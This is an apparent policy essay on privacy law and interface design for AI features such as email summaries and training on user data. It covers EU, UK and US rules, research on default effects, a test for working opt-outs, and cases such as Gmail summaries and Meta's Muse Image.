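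EU legislators took a broad view of interception in 2021, when they passed a temporary exemption to let providers keep scanning messages for images of child sexual abuse, though some lawyers doubt that analysing a message already in the recipient's inbox counts. If providers needed a special law for that scanning, they probably need some form of permission to analyse messages for a convenience feature too. The provider in Lyon should therefore ask the account holder first, whatever it concludes about the GDPR.

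It is less clear whether "the users concerned" includes the sender. If it does, even a summary that the sister requests would need her brother's agreement. In 2021 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, backed a replacement law that would have required only the requesting user's consent for purely individual use that did not harm other people's rights. The Commission abandoned that law in 2025, so the question is still open.

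Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive requires a company to get consent before storing information on a person's device or reading what is already there, unless the storage or access is strictly necessary for a service the person explicitly requested. The Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed in *Planet49* that the rule applies even if the information is not personal data. AI that runs on the device is not automatically exempt. A company that puts an unrequested AI app on a French customer's computer is storing information there, and would have to explain why it did not ask for consent.

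### Training on what people made public

Legal disputes came to focus mainly on training because it uses the data of millions of people and is hard to undo. In December 2024, at the Irish authority's request, the Board adopted Opinion 28/2024 on AI models. The Board accepted that legitimate interests can be the legal basis for both developing and deploying a model, provided the controller passes the full test each time.

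The Board asks whether the developer could reach its goal with less personal data or none. In the balancing test, it pays close attention to what people could reasonably expect, which depends partly on whether they made the data public, how they are connected to the company and whether they know the data are online. Disclosing the use in a privacy policy is not enough by itself to create that expectation. Safeguards beyond the legal minimum can help, such as a waiting period between the notice and the training, or an opt-out that requires no reasons.

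The European Data Protection Board accepts that a trained model falls outside the GDPR only if the likelihood of extracting people's data from it, or of obtaining the data through ordinary queries, is insignificant. If the model contains personal data, unlawful training can make its later use unlawful too. A company that deploys someone else's model should therefore check how the developer trained it.

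Five months later a German court applied the test to Meta. The company planned to start training its AI on May 27, 2025, using adults' public posts on Facebook and Instagram in the EU, and users who disagreed had to object. A consumer association, the Verbraucherzentrale NRW, asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an emergency injunction. The court refused on May 23 (case 15 UKl 2/25).

The judges considered Meta's purpose legitimate and saw no equally effective but less intrusive way to achieve it. They gave weight to the fact that the posts were already public and that search engines could find many of them. Meta had notified users in the apps and by email, and said it would remove details such as full names and telephone numbers from the training data. Users could object or make their posts private. The court also found no breach of the Digital Markets Act, because Meta was not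 linking a particular person's data across its two services.

The court took a bolder step on sensitive data. It reasoned that users who posted about their own health had made that information public, but had not done so for friends they mentioned. For those friends, it borrowed from the case law on search engines and held that the prohibition on processing sensitive data takes effect only once the person asks for removal. If someone posts publicly about a cousin's cancer, the cousin must therefore find out about the post and ask for its removal.

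The consumer association still had serious doubts about the training. The privacy group noyb pointed out that the Court of Justice had not let Meta rely on legitimate interests for personalised advertising, and asked why AI training should be easier. The objection is a serious one, although the advertising used data about private browsing, while the training used public posts. The rule for third parties is the weakest part of the judgment, because a developer can't easily remove a person's data from a trained model the way a search engine can remove a link when someone complains.

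Later rulings haven't settled the issue. In August 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein rejected a similar application from the Dutch foundation SOMI for lack of urgency. That December the Court of Justice held in *Russmedia* that an online marketplace must identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them. The case did not concern AI training, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a company may wait for a complaint before acting.

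The Cologne judgment is a provisional decision from a single court. It is also weak support for training on email, because much of its reasoning depends on the posts being public.

### Objecting, with or without an account

Anyone whose data a company processes on the basis of legitimate interests may object under Article 21, giving reasons related to their own situation. The company must then stop unless it can demonstrate compelling grounds that override the person's interests, or it needs the data for legal claims. Objections to direct marketing require no reasons, and the company must always comply.

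The brother can use this right even without an account. He can write to the provider's privacy contact, give his email address and say which processing he objects to. His reasons might be that he writes about his mother's illness, never chose this provider and can't see or change his sister's settings. He should ask the provider to leave his messages out of automatic summaries and any training, and to delete what it has already derived from them. If the sister's account belongs to her employer, he should write to the employer.

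The provider normally has one month to reply and can't charge him a fee. It may check that the address is his, but making him open an account to object would be hard to justify. He can also ask it to restrict the processing while it considers his objection. To comply, it would have to recognise his address in other people's inboxes, much as a spam filter recognises a blocked sender.

The right to object helps the brother only if he knows about it. Companies must draw people's attention to it no later than their first communication with them, but the provider may never communicate with him. He would also have to object separately to every provider his correspondents use, and do so before training begins, since the company can seldom undo it afterwards.

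### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Its changes to the AI Act's deadlines have been in force since July 2026, but its changes to data protection are not yet law, as Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus*.

The Commission wanted a new Article 88c in the GDPR to confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI systems. Because it includes operation, the proposal covers run-time features such as the email summary as well as training. According to ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI*, a new exception in Article 9 would cover sensitive data that ends up in training sets.

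In February 2026, the Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, supported the AI provision if it came with safeguards (Agence Europe, 2026). They opposed a separate plan to change the definition of personal data, which the Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned "would significantly narrow the concept" (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*).

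Member states at first went further than the two authorities. Their first draft dropped the new definition, a change the digital rights network EDRi welcomed in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), and in April they rejected Article 88c altogether. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), from the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, had supported the article and regretted the changes. By September, Ireland, as chair of the Council, had brought the article back as Article 88bis.

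The Council agreed its position on October 21, as it announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. The text keeps the definition of personal data and allows AI processing on the basis of legitimate interests. Whatever the legal basis, every use of personal data for AI would require safeguards, and people would have the right to object.

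In *KI*, published in September, noyb called the plan a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. It argued that the September draft would no longer require companies to balance interests case by case, even for people who had never been their customers. Cornelißen reports that the October text keeps the balancing, because it is part of the legal basis to which Article 88bis refers. If so, noyb's claim about balancing no longer holds, but it is right that the provision would reach people who had never been a company's customers.

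For the email in Lyon, the Council's text would settle the easiest part of the test, whether running an AI feature can be a legitimate interest. The provider would still have to show that the processing is necessary and that the rights and interests of the people affected don't override its own. The exception for sensitive data would probably not help, since it covers traces that a company did not mean to collect and must delete when it finds them, and health information is the main content of a thread about a mother's illness.

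The Council also wants to keep the ePrivacy rule on devices, with clearer exceptions. One exception covers a service the user expressly asks for, including its functions. Companies may argue that an AI feature added later is one of those functions, and the final wording should make clear whether it is.

Consumer and civil society groups still oppose much of the package. BEUC, the European consumer federation, lists legitimate interests as a legal basis for AI training among its main concerns in *EU adopts the AI Omnibus*. On the first anniversary of the proposal, a coalition of NGOs, unions, academics and businesses warned that the proposal would weaken fundamental rights and create more legal uncertainty (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026).

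The proposed changes to the law can't pass until the European Parliament has a position. noyb's *Ranking* counts more than 1,000 amendments tabled by its members on the GDPR and ePrivacy. Rudl expected a position in February 2027. But *Digital Omnibus*, from the Swedish business confederation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that the Parliament's negotiations were on hold in early December because of a split in its largest group, the centre-right EPP. For now, anyone deciding on a feature has to apply the existing law.

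### The United Kingdom and the US states

The UK kept the GDPR's structure after leaving the EU, so the same three bases and the same test apply. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 created a list of "recognised" legitimate interests that need no balancing, such as preventing crime and protecting vulnerable people. The list does not include AI features or AI training. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, thinks legitimate interests is probably the only basis available for training generative AI on data scraped from the web, and it expects developers to show why they need the data. In September 2024, when Meta resumed its plans to train on British users' public posts, the office said it had not approved the plans.

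About twenty US states have general privacy laws. Most let people refuse targeted advertising, the sale of their data and some kinds of profiling, and many require consent for sensitive data. An email summary involves no sale or advertising, so the right to refuse often doesn't apply to it. Many of the laws also exclude people acting as employees or on behalf of a business, though California's does not.

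Some states go further. California's regulations limit the use of personal data to what is reasonably necessary and proportionate, and consider consumers' reasonable expectations. A Connecticut law that took effect in July 2026 makes companies disclose whether they use personal data to train large language models. Maryland lets companies collect only the data reasonably necessary to provide a product or service that the person the data is about requested. A woman in Baltimore who never asked for summaries could argue that she requested only email. Her brother, who emailed her, requested nothing from her provider, so a strict reading of the Maryland rule would protect him better than most US privacy laws do. However, the rule governs collection, and the provider will say it had already collected his message to deliver it. US wiretap law may offer him a stronger claim.

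## Choosing whether a feature starts on or off

Where the law leaves a choice, a designer or administrator decides whether a feature starts on or off, and most people leave it that way. Psychologists call this tendency the *default effect*. It gives whoever picks the setting a lot of influence over users and makes opt-out rates hard to interpret.

### Why people keep the preset

Researchers usually offer three explanations for why people keep default settings. Changing a setting takes effort, because people have to find it and work out what it does. They may also take the default as a recommendation from whoever chose it. Or they may treat it as something they already have, so changing it feels like a loss, and losses tend to weigh more than equal gains.

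The right remedy depends on why people leave a feature on. Making it easier to turn off helps if effort is the obstacle, but does little for people who think the company has advised them to keep it. If people grow attached to a feature as they use it, they will answer differently when asked whether they want it after a month than on the first day.

Many people also don't know that there is a setting for AI features. Experiments on defaults usually show participants the choice, but a woman who finds summaries in her inbox one morning may never see the setting.

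### Pensions and organ donors

The best-known field evidence comes from pensions. Madrian and Shea (2000), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large US company that changed how staff joined its 401(k), a workplace retirement plan. Employees used to join by form or telephone. From April 1998 the company enrolled new staff automatically, put 3% of their pay into a money market fund, and let them leave or change the rate at any time. After three to fifteen months, 86% of people hired in the year after the change were in the plan, compared with 37% of those hired in the year before it. The company had also dropped a one-year waiting period, but that seems to have made almost no difference.

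The preset also influenced how much people saved. Among the automatically enrolled participants, 76% contributed exactly 3%, a rate that only about one in ten earlier participants had chosen. Madrian and Shea's figures suggest that about one in eight new employees would have joined anyway at a different rate, but stayed at 3%.

This study should encourage supporters of default-on features. The gap in participation between the highest and lowest paid shrank from about 55 percentage points to 15, so the default raised participation most among the people least likely to sign up by themselves. It also seems to have raised participation more than information could. Other studies credited employers' financial education with an increase of 8 to 12 points, while Madrian and Shea projected about 25 points from automatic enrolment. However, the money went into the employees' own accounts, and enrolling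 one employee did not affect anyone else's pay, whereas an email summary gives its user no money and also affects the people who wrote the emails.

Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein drew wide attention to defaults with a 2003 study of organ donation. They asked 161 people online to imagine moving to a new state. 42% chose to be donors when the preset was not to donate, 82% when it was to donate, and 79% when there was no preset. Changing the answer took one click, so effort explains little of the difference. They also compared European countries. Between 4% and 28% of people counted as donors where they had to sign up, compared with 86% to almost 100% where they were donors unless they opted out.

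In the European figures, everyone who had not refused counts as having agreed. *Nudging to donate organs* points out that people in opt-out countries are not necessarily more willing to donate. The online experiment has a different weakness, since its participants only imagined making a decision.

In *Increasing Organ Donor Registration as a Means to Increase Transplantation*, Kessler and Roth (2025) tested real decisions by connecting their software to the Massachusetts donor registry. Some of the 1,043 participants saw a box they could tick or ignore, and others had to answer yes or no. Among people not yet registered, requiring an answer did not increase the sign-up rate. The study could not test opt-out registration because US law doesn't allow it. Fewer than 1% of registered donors withdrew during the study, while 27% of unregistered participants signed up, apparently because many had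 been willing all along and only needed to be asked.

More organ donor registrations don't necessarily produce more transplants. In *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults*, Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues (2025) compared six countries that switched to opt-out with 18 that kept opt-in. Deceased donors rose by an average of 1.21 per million people a year, which could be chance, while living donors fell by 4.59 per million, or 29%. Follow-up surveys and experiments suggested that people thought the new default had solved the shortage. A software company should likewise be careful about using the number of accounts with a feature on to measure how many people it helps.

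### How large the effect is

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 comparisons of opt-in and opt-out versions of a choice, covering 73,675 people. For yes-or-no choices, uptake was on average 27 percentage points higher when people had to opt out rather than opt in. Results varied widely, with 46 comparisons showing the expected effect, ten showing no clear effect and two showing the opposite effect. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) contrasts this spread with earlier descriptions of default effects as "powerful and law-like".

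Two assistants rated how strongly each study's design would trigger the three proposed causes. Defaults had larger effects when the preset looked like a recommendation or the status quo. The ease of switching made no measurable difference, but few of the experiments varied it, so this result doesn't justify making an off switch hard to find. Defaults also had larger effects on consumer choices than on environmental ones, perhaps because people hold firmer views about the environment. Most of the variation in these effects remained unexplained.

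Nobody can therefore apply the 27 points to an email summary. Distrust might make the effect smaller, though only among people who notice the default. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite an experiment in which defaults had less influence on people who distrusted whoever had set them, and most US adults have little confidence in AI companies.

### Reading a low opt-out rate

Both sides cite Firefox as a test case. By August 2026, about 1% of its users had turned AI off completely and 3% had turned off specific features. According to Enzor-DeMeo, users were more likely to reject features that felt like generative AI, while most people found things like translation useful. The Next Web's *Firefox's AI kill switch exists. Only 1% of users have flipped it* puts Firefox's monthly users at around 200 million. If the percentages apply to all of them, about 8 million people turned something off. The controls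 are in the desktop version, so the real number is probably lower.

Either most people are content with the features, or many dislike them but few turn them off. If most are content, opt-outs should stay near 4% even when Mozilla shows every user the switch, and people who start with AI off should turn much of it on once they hear about it. If many dislike the features, opt-outs should jump when users see the switch, and people who start with AI off should mostly leave it off.

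Firefox users also have less to refuse than Gmail users, because much of the browser's AI runs only when someone uses it. According to Mozilla's *Block generative AI features with Firefox AI controls*, link previews produce key points only after the user clicks and holds a link, so anyone who dislikes that function can leave it unused.

The count may also miss some objectors. Mozilla's *Data Collection* explains that Firefox measures usage by default but lets users turn this off. If the percentages come from that measurement, they leave out people who turned it off, who are probably warier of AI than most.

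An opt-out rate can greatly understate how many people object to a feature. In an invented example, a mail service with 10,000 users switches on automatic summaries, and 20% of them, or 2,000 people, object. Only 10% of the objectors, or 200 people, know about the setting, and half of those finish the steps to turn summaries off. The company sees 100 opt-outs, a rate of 1%, and may well announce that 99% of its users are happy.

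The opt-out rate is the share of users who object, multiplied by the share of objectors who know about the setting, multiplied by the share of those who finish the steps. The company sees only the result, which is the same in very different situations:

| Users who object | Objectors who know of the setting | Of those, people who finish | Opt-out rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 100% | 1% |
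| 20% | 10% | 50% | 1% |
| 50% | 4% | 50% | 1% |

If nobody turns the feature off by accident or for an unrelated reason, a 1% opt-out rate means that at least 1% of users object, but the share could be much higher. Suppose 10% of users object, but only a tenth of them know about the setting and turn the feature off. If the company then emails everyone and 60% of the objectors now know about the setting and use it, the opt-out rate rises to 6% without anyone changing their mind.

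Something similar happened with organ donation. England and the Netherlands both switched to opt-out in 2020, and *Five years after introduction of an opt-out consent system for organ donation* (Jansen, Wind and colleagues, 2026) compares the results. In England, where nobody has to answer, 4% of residents have registered a refusal. The Netherlands asked every adult, and 31% have registered a refusal. Another 24% are recorded as "no objection", the category for people who did not reply.

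The two countries differ in other ways, and the new law may itself have provoked some refusals. But refusals also rose within the Netherlands, from 16% in 2017 to 39% in 2025 among potential donors in intensive care whose registrations were checked. Families were also not convinced that silence meant agreement. In both countries, fewer than half agreed to donation when the dead person had never registered a choice.

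### Finding out what people want

A company can learn much more by asking users directly, with neither answer preselected and no way to continue without choosing one.

A company could also randomise the default, starting some new users with the feature on and others with it off. Suppose that after three months 95% of the first group have it on, but only 10% of the second. The default has then decided the outcome for about 85 people in every 100, and neither figure measures demand. If the results were 80% and 75%, most people would be getting the setting they want whatever the default. A third group that had to choose would show how many of the 85 in the first case would accept the feature when asked.

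Comparing regions where Gmail's features start on with regions where they start off would be a poor substitute, because their people and laws also differ.

Mozilla already has a system for releasing features to a subset of its users, so it could run a trial of this kind. If the feature reads private messages, the company would process the messages of everyone in the "on" group without asking them, so the trial would need the same legal basis as a full launch. Comparing "off" with "ask" avoids most of that problem.

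Forced choices also have flaws. Some people click whatever makes the question go away, and the wording can sway others. Kessler and Roth's results suggest that showing people the choice matters more than making them answer. The company could ask again after a few weeks, when people know what the feature is like.

Apple introduced a forced choice on a very large scale in April 2021, when it began requiring iPhone apps to ask before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. People can allow or refuse the tracking, and neither answer is preset. Some people never see the prompt because they have set their phones to refuse all such requests, and leaving them out gives a higher consent rate than counting them as refusals. Either rate would be a poor guide to how many people would accept AI features, because tracking gives people little that they would notice, whereas a translation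 or a summary may be useful to them.

### Five ways to start a feature

Switching a feature on by default makes the most sense when it provides protection that people shouldn't have to think about. The people most likely to install a malicious browser add-on, for example, are probably the least likely to look for a defence against it. Firefox fetches a list of malicious add-ons from Mozilla's servers. Mozilla's policy normally requires an ordinary setting to disable any such connection, but it allows the control for this one to be on an advanced configuration page.

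There is also a strong case for turning some accessibility features on by default. When someone adds an image to a PDF, Firefox can suggest alt text, a written description that software reads aloud to blind people. A blind reader can't turn this feature on in the writer's browser. If it started off, many writers would never discover it, and more images would reach blind readers without a description.

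Leaving a feature off by default protects people who never open their settings and means that everyone who uses it has chosen it. Firefox's sidebar chatbot works this way. But people who would like a feature may never find it if it is off. Similarly, over a quarter of Kessler and Roth's unregistered participants signed up only when someone asked them. Low use of such a feature is therefore weak evidence that people dislike it.

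Asking each user once whether they want the feature takes one interruption and gives the company a real answer. The question works badly during setup, when people face a series of questions about things they haven't tried. The designer also has to decide what happens if someone closes the question without answering. It is an opt-in only if the feature then stays off. The Dutch organ donor register asked everyone but treated silence as no objection, and a software company that did the same would have built an opt-out.

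People who are asked at first use have a task in mind and can judge whether the feature would help. Firefox's Smart Window, an AI assistant still in testing, works with open tabs and browsing history only when the user permits it, according to Mozilla's *Choose the level of AI integration in your browser with Firefox*. This approach suits a feature that runs unprompted, such as an automatic summary, only if the software withholds the first summary until the user has answered.

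A single opt-in can also cover too much. Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026) argue this about artists' work in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*, and propose checking permission against each intended use. Similarly, someone who lets an AI assistant compare two hotel pages may not want it to read last month's browsing history.

Many products could turn their harmless features on by default and leave the rest off. This would give most people simple conveniences without exposing their private material, but someone has to decide which features are harmless. Mozilla's AI controls cover generative features but not older machine learning that classifies, ranks or personalises. That distinction depends on the technique, which is a poor guide to how intrusive a feature is. A system that ranks articles by studying what someone reads may reveal more about them than a tool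 that translates one page. Sorting features by what they do with people's data is safer.

### Criteria for choosing

Every default will be wrong for some people. Starting off deprives those who would have liked the feature, and starting on imposes it on those who would have refused. If nobody ever changed the setting, starting on would do more good than harm only when:

*share who want it × what each of them gains > share who object × what each of them loses*

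If 80% of users favour a feature and 20% object to it, turning it on by default does more good than harm as long as an objector loses less than four times what a supporter gains. Spelling suggestions easily meet this condition. Summaries of private letters might not, and people who think a company shouldn't read letters without being asked will reject the whole calculation. The formula still helps explain why four facts about a feature matter so much.

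If an AI feature reads people's messages, photographs or documents, the company should leave it off and ask before turning it on, even where the law doesn't require this. An unwanted button is a nuisance, but having software read this content is a much greater loss to people who object.

Whether a feature should start on or off depends on how it affects other people as well as its users. Everyone who writes to a user may lose something, and the user can't consent on their behalf. Some features benefit other people, as with alt text, and that counts in favour of starting them on.

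Whether a feature should start on or off depends partly on whether its effects can be undone. A person can close an unwanted sidebar, but they can't recall meeting notes that have gone to twelve people or easily remove their messages from a trained model. Turning a feature on by default makes this worse, because people who never chose it tend to discover it late. If the effects are permanent, the feature should stay off until the person agrees, even if it is popular.

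A company that wants high usage figures benefits from starting a feature on, even if nobody likes it. A useful test is whether the company would choose the same default if it could never count its users or announce the number. If the company gets most of the benefit, it should have to persuade people to switch the feature on.

Applied to some common features, the criteria give these results:

| Feature | Reads private content? | Affects others? | Can anyone undo it? | Who gains? | Suggested start |
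|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of malicious add-ons | No | Hardly | Yes | The user | On |
| Suggested alt text | An image the user adds | Mostly helps readers | Yes, by editing it | Readers and the user | On |
| Automatic email summaries | Yes | Everyone who writes to the user | Mostly, if nothing is kept | The user and the company | Off; ask once |
| Automatic meeting notes | Yes | Everyone on the call | Hardly, once they are sent | The organiser, absentees and the company | Off; ask at each meeting |
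| Training on private messages | Yes | Everyone who writes to the user | Hardly | Mostly the company | Off |

Some features need to be split before the criteria can be applied sensibly. Live captions process the speech of everyone in a meeting, which is a reason to have them off by default. But a deaf employee would then have to turn them on every time, and might miss the first few minutes. The designer can make the saved transcript a separate feature that is off by default, delete the caption text as it leaves the screen, and let her keep captions on for all her meetings.

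## Building an opt-out that works

When a feature is on by default, people who would have refused it depend on the off switch. A company can provide one that few people find, or that stops only part of the feature, and still say everyone had a choice. An opt-out should count only if it meets six requirements, which anyone with the product can check.

| The opt-out must | How to check | It fails if |
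|---|---|---|
| be findable | Start from the feature itself, without a help page, and look for the switch | people need outside instructions, or their device doesn't show the switch |
| take no more steps than accepting | Count every click needed to refuse and every click needed to accept | refusing takes longer or requires proof of identity |
| cover the whole feature | Refuse, then use the product on a phone, in a browser and in related apps | the feature still runs somewhere |
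| cost nothing unrelated | List everything else that stopped working | an older or separate function has gone |
| persist | Note the settings, date and version, and look again after the next update | the feature has come back |
| reach data already taken | Look for what the feature made earlier, and ask the company about stored copies and training | earlier results remain, or the company won't say |

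Accepting a default-on feature takes no steps, so on a strict reading almost every such feature fails the second requirement. A feature would pass if its maker showed a notice before it first ran, with "No" as easy to press as "OK". A more lenient reviewer can compare turning the feature off with turning it back on. The reviewer would then catch a switch that is harder to turn off than on, but would excuse the company for never having asked.

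California's privacy regulations contain a similar requirement, called "symmetry in choice". According to Prighter's *Requirements for Methods for Submitting CCPA Requests and Obtaining Consumer Consent*, the path to a more private option must not be longer, harder or slower than the path to a less private one. Traverse Legal's *CCPA 2026 Regulations* lists designs that break this rule, including a choice between only "Yes" and "Ask me later", which gives people no way to say no. The rule covers requests and consent under the state's privacy act, so it doesn't apply to every AI switch, but designers can follow it even where it doesn't apply.

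A reviewer should run the test separately for the feature and for training, since opting out of one may leave the other on. EFF's *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026) argues that people should always be able to refuse training, and treats removing the features as a separate problem.

### The test on Gmail's summaries

Suppose the woman in Ohio wants Gmail to stop summarising her brother's messages. The summary appears at the top of the thread, but she has to go to the settings to turn it off. In a browser, she clicks the gear icon and "See all settings", then scrolls down to the Google Workspace smart features. She opens that menu, turns off the switch for Workspace and saves. The opt-out does poorly on the first requirement because someone looking for the word "summary" could easily miss a heading about smart features.

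Turning off the summaries takes her five clicks and some scrolling, while accepting them took no clicks. Turning them back on takes the same five clicks, so Gmail meets only the lenient version of the second requirement.

She opens several long threads in the browser and on her phone to check that the opt-out covers both. Gmail will still sort her mail and suggest replies, which is fine if she objects only to summaries. Someone who wants no AI in Gmail has to turn off both settings and will lose the inbox tabs, which Gmail has had since 2013.

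Gmail fails the fourth requirement because turning off automatic summaries also turns off the side-panel assistant. She may want to keep the assistant, since it runs only when she asks. Google could fix this with a separate switch for automatic summaries, preferably on the summary itself.

She can't test in one sitting whether the opt-out persists. She should take a screenshot of the settings and compare it with the settings after the next update. She also can't tell what happened to earlier summaries without asking the company.

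### How interfaces steer people towards AI

The off switch is harder to find when the rest of the screen is arranged to get people to use the feature. *Imposing AI* (Beignon, Thibault and Maudet, 2025) documents how software companies do this. Over four months from September 2024, the three design researchers collected 90 screenshots and descriptions of recent AI-related changes in 53 programs and apps. They drew on their own software, asked colleagues, friends and family, and put out calls on the social network Mastodon. They included only features that companies labelled as AI, in products that had previously worked without generative AI.

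The researchers grouped the examples by shared tactics, then compared these with an existing catalogue of deceptive design patterns, interface designs that limit people's ability to choose freely. They found that companies used two broad strategies, giving AI features an advantage over the functions people already used and presenting AI in ways that made it harder to resist.

The first strategy often means putting AI where people will touch it. In Notion, a note-taking program, AI took up nearly a third of the toolbar, and users could open the assistant by accident by pressing the space bar, whereas other commands needed a slash. Snapchat kept its AI assistant above conversations with friends, even for people who never used it, and they couldn't remove it. Adobe Photoshop showed users a pop-up about generative AI, then a second message suggesting the same feature when they closed the first.

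Some of the examples fail the test. The exercise app Strava added AI comments to people's workouts without a way to turn them off. New Notion databases came with an AI summary field that users could "ignore" but, unlike other fields, could not delete. On Google Play, users could turn off one AI feature only temporarily. The social network X let people refuse to have their data used for training, but the setting was five steps away. Beignon and colleagues contrast these hidden training controls with the bright, animated buttons that promote AI features.

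The second strategy uses words and pictures. Companies mark AI with sparkles, as if it were magic, or call it a "copilot" or "companion". The French search engine Qwant promised a "flash" answer that appeared well after the ordinary results had loaded. Beignon and colleagues argue that this language and imagery hides a feature's weaknesses and leads users to blame themselves when it works badly. This part of the study is more speculative, because the researchers did not ask users how they understood the words and pictures.

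The study shows that these designs exist but can't show how common they are. The researchers noticed the trend first and then looked for examples, mostly in software they and their contacts used. They acknowledge that the collection isn't representative, so they give no percentages. Some of the interfaces had already changed when they submitted the paper. Their main concern was the environmental impact of AI, and they don't claim that designers meant to trick anyone. Users usually know that they are using AI but can't keep the product they chose, so the researchers concede that "deceptive" is an imperfect word.

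### Where opt-outs have failed

When a company bundles AI with other features, people who refuse the AI lose those features too. Gmail users lose their inbox tabs, and schools that reject Google's AI lose Search, which is a bigger loss. Bundling can also raise prices. Microsoft charged more for its consumer Office subscriptions when it added Copilot, and Australia's competition regulator accused it of hiding the cheaper plan without Copilot.

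Only administrators can change some settings, such as Google Meet's consent option and the automatic installation of Microsoft's Copilot app. The test has to start from the account of the person who wants to refuse, because an administrator will find these settings in a minute and may conclude that the opt-out works.

The best-documented cases of opt-outs that cover only part of a service come from advertising. In early 2026 Disney agreed to pay $2.75 million, then a record under California's privacy act, to settle a case brought by the state's attorney general. According to JD Supra's *California Imposes Largest CCPA Fine to Date on Disney*, opting out through Disney's web form stopped data sharing through the company's own advertising platform, but Disney kept selling data to outside advertising companies and sharing it with them. Disney also allegedly sent people who used its television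 apps to other devices to opt out, knowing that this would not affect the apps (Cooley, 2026). The judgment requires Disney to apply an opt-out made through an account to every streaming service connected to that account. An opt-out for AI features that run in an email app, a browser and a phone's operating system could easily have the same fault.

Identity checks are another obstacle. California's privacy regulator found that Ford broke the law by making people verify their identity before processing their opt-outs, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Pushes Companies to Bolster Data Sharing Opt Outs*. A check makes sense before a company hands over someone's data, because an impostor could misuse it, but an impostor who opts a stranger out of data sales does much less harm.

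*Instagram Users Raise Privacy Concerns Over Meta's AI Image Tool* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that in July 2026 several Instagram users said the setting for Meta's image generator had switched itself back on after they opted out, and that one posted a screen recording. These claims are plausible but unconfirmed. A recording can show a switch moving back, but not whether Meta's servers had stored the user's choice. The app might have failed to save the choice, or might have displayed it wrongly during a staged release.

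David Bushell's complaint about Apple Intelligence is better supported, because Apple's guides confirm that the switch he used is gone. A company that redesigns its settings should preserve users' earlier opt-outs, and if the new controls don't match the old one, it should turn off everything the old one covered.

### Muse Image

On July 7, 2026, Meta launched Muse Image, an image generator that could draw on public Instagram accounts. A user typed an account's name in the Meta AI app to get a picture based on that account's photographs. Meta excluded private accounts and those of people under 18, and gave everyone else a setting to opt out.

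Meta described the setting as easy to use. MacRumors' *Stop Others Using Your Instagram Photos in AI Prompts* (2026) tells readers to open their profile, then the menu, then "Settings and activity", scroll to "Sharing and Reuse", and turn off separate switches for posts and reels. The setting appeared only in the mobile app, according to FindLaw. Meta was also still rolling it out, so MacRumors told readers who couldn't see it to check again in a day or two. Some people may therefore have had to wait for the setting while others could already use their photographs in AI prompts.

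The switches blocked new pictures, but those that people had already generated remained available, as Ticong explains in *Meta's Muse Image Faces Backlash Over Instagram Consent*. Even if Meta had deleted its own copies, it could not have recalled pictures that users had downloaded or posted elsewhere.

The opt-out's worst fault was that it depended on people knowing about the tool. The Identity Theft Resource Center's *Ex-Muse Me?* (2026) reports that a CNET reporter used the tool to make an image of a colleague as a pirate in under a minute, and the colleague had no idea until someone told her. Meta already notified account holders when other public accounts reused their posts in remixes or stickers, but it made an exception for AI. Thurrott's *Meta’s New AI Image Generator Can Use Public Instagram Photos* quotes Meta's support page: "You will not be notified about content created using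 AI features at Meta."

To keep her photographs out of Muse Image, the colleague would have had to hear about the feature, realise that it included her account, find the setting and change it before anyone typed her name. News of the setting spread through social media posts and the press, which are more likely to reach people who follow technology than people who rarely open Instagram. Meta could have written to every account holder, but if it had sent the notice on launch day, the first users could still have used people's photographs before they could opt out.

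The setting also belonged to an account, and accounts can include photos of other people. A man with no Instagram account may appear in his friend's public holiday photos. He had no setting to change, and his friend's decision to leave hers on didn't show what he wanted.

Meta said in its defence that it had built in controls and safeguards from the start. It blocked violent, sexual and defamatory images of real people, and let anyone report an objectionable picture. These measures could limit the worst abuse, but the person in a picture could report it only after seeing it. Many people would also object to a harmless picture of themselves that they hadn't agreed to.

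Critics focused on the default. Thorin Klosowski of EFF argued that the setting should have been opt-in because it used photos people had posted over many years for a new purpose. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA called "anything other than a clear and conspicuous opt-in" unacceptable, according to the Reuters story carried by Euronext. Alexandr Wang, who leads the Meta lab that built the generator, told Axios that the company was thinking about what to do next.

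Meta withdrew the feature on July 10. Stan (2026), in *Meta pulls Muse Image AI after Hollywood privacy backlash*, says Meta pulled Muse Image from Instagram and the Meta AI app, but the notice added to Meta's *Introducing Muse Image* (2026) covers only the option to name public accounts. Quartz (2026) reports that the generator stayed available in WhatsApp and the Meta AI app.

The law firm CMS's *Meta's Muse image rollout shows why transparency matters in AI* (2026) presents the dispute as one about training, but when a user named an account, the feature used that account's photographs at run time to make a particular picture. Someone who had successfully refused AI training could still have appeared in a generated picture, for example as a pirate.

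### One refusal for many services

Even a perfect opt-out becomes a burden when people have to repeat it for every product. Global Privacy Control (GPC) lets people refuse once for many websites. When someone turns it on, their browser sends each site a one-bit signal that means "do not sell or share my personal information" (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining GPC*). An earlier signal, Do Not Track, had a similar purpose, but no law required websites to obey it and most ignored it.

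Haynes Boone lists twelve states that require businesses to honour opt-out signals such as GPC: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Delaware, Maryland, Minnesota, Montana, Nebraska, New Hampshire, New Jersey, Oregon and Texas. From January 1, 2027, California will also require every web browser to offer a signal, though people will still have to turn it on (Mahoney, 2026, *California's Opt Me Out Act*). On December 4, 2026, the state's privacy regulator, CalPrivacy (2026), opened a consultation on rules that would name GPC and require websites to honour a signal before loading trackers used to sell or share data.

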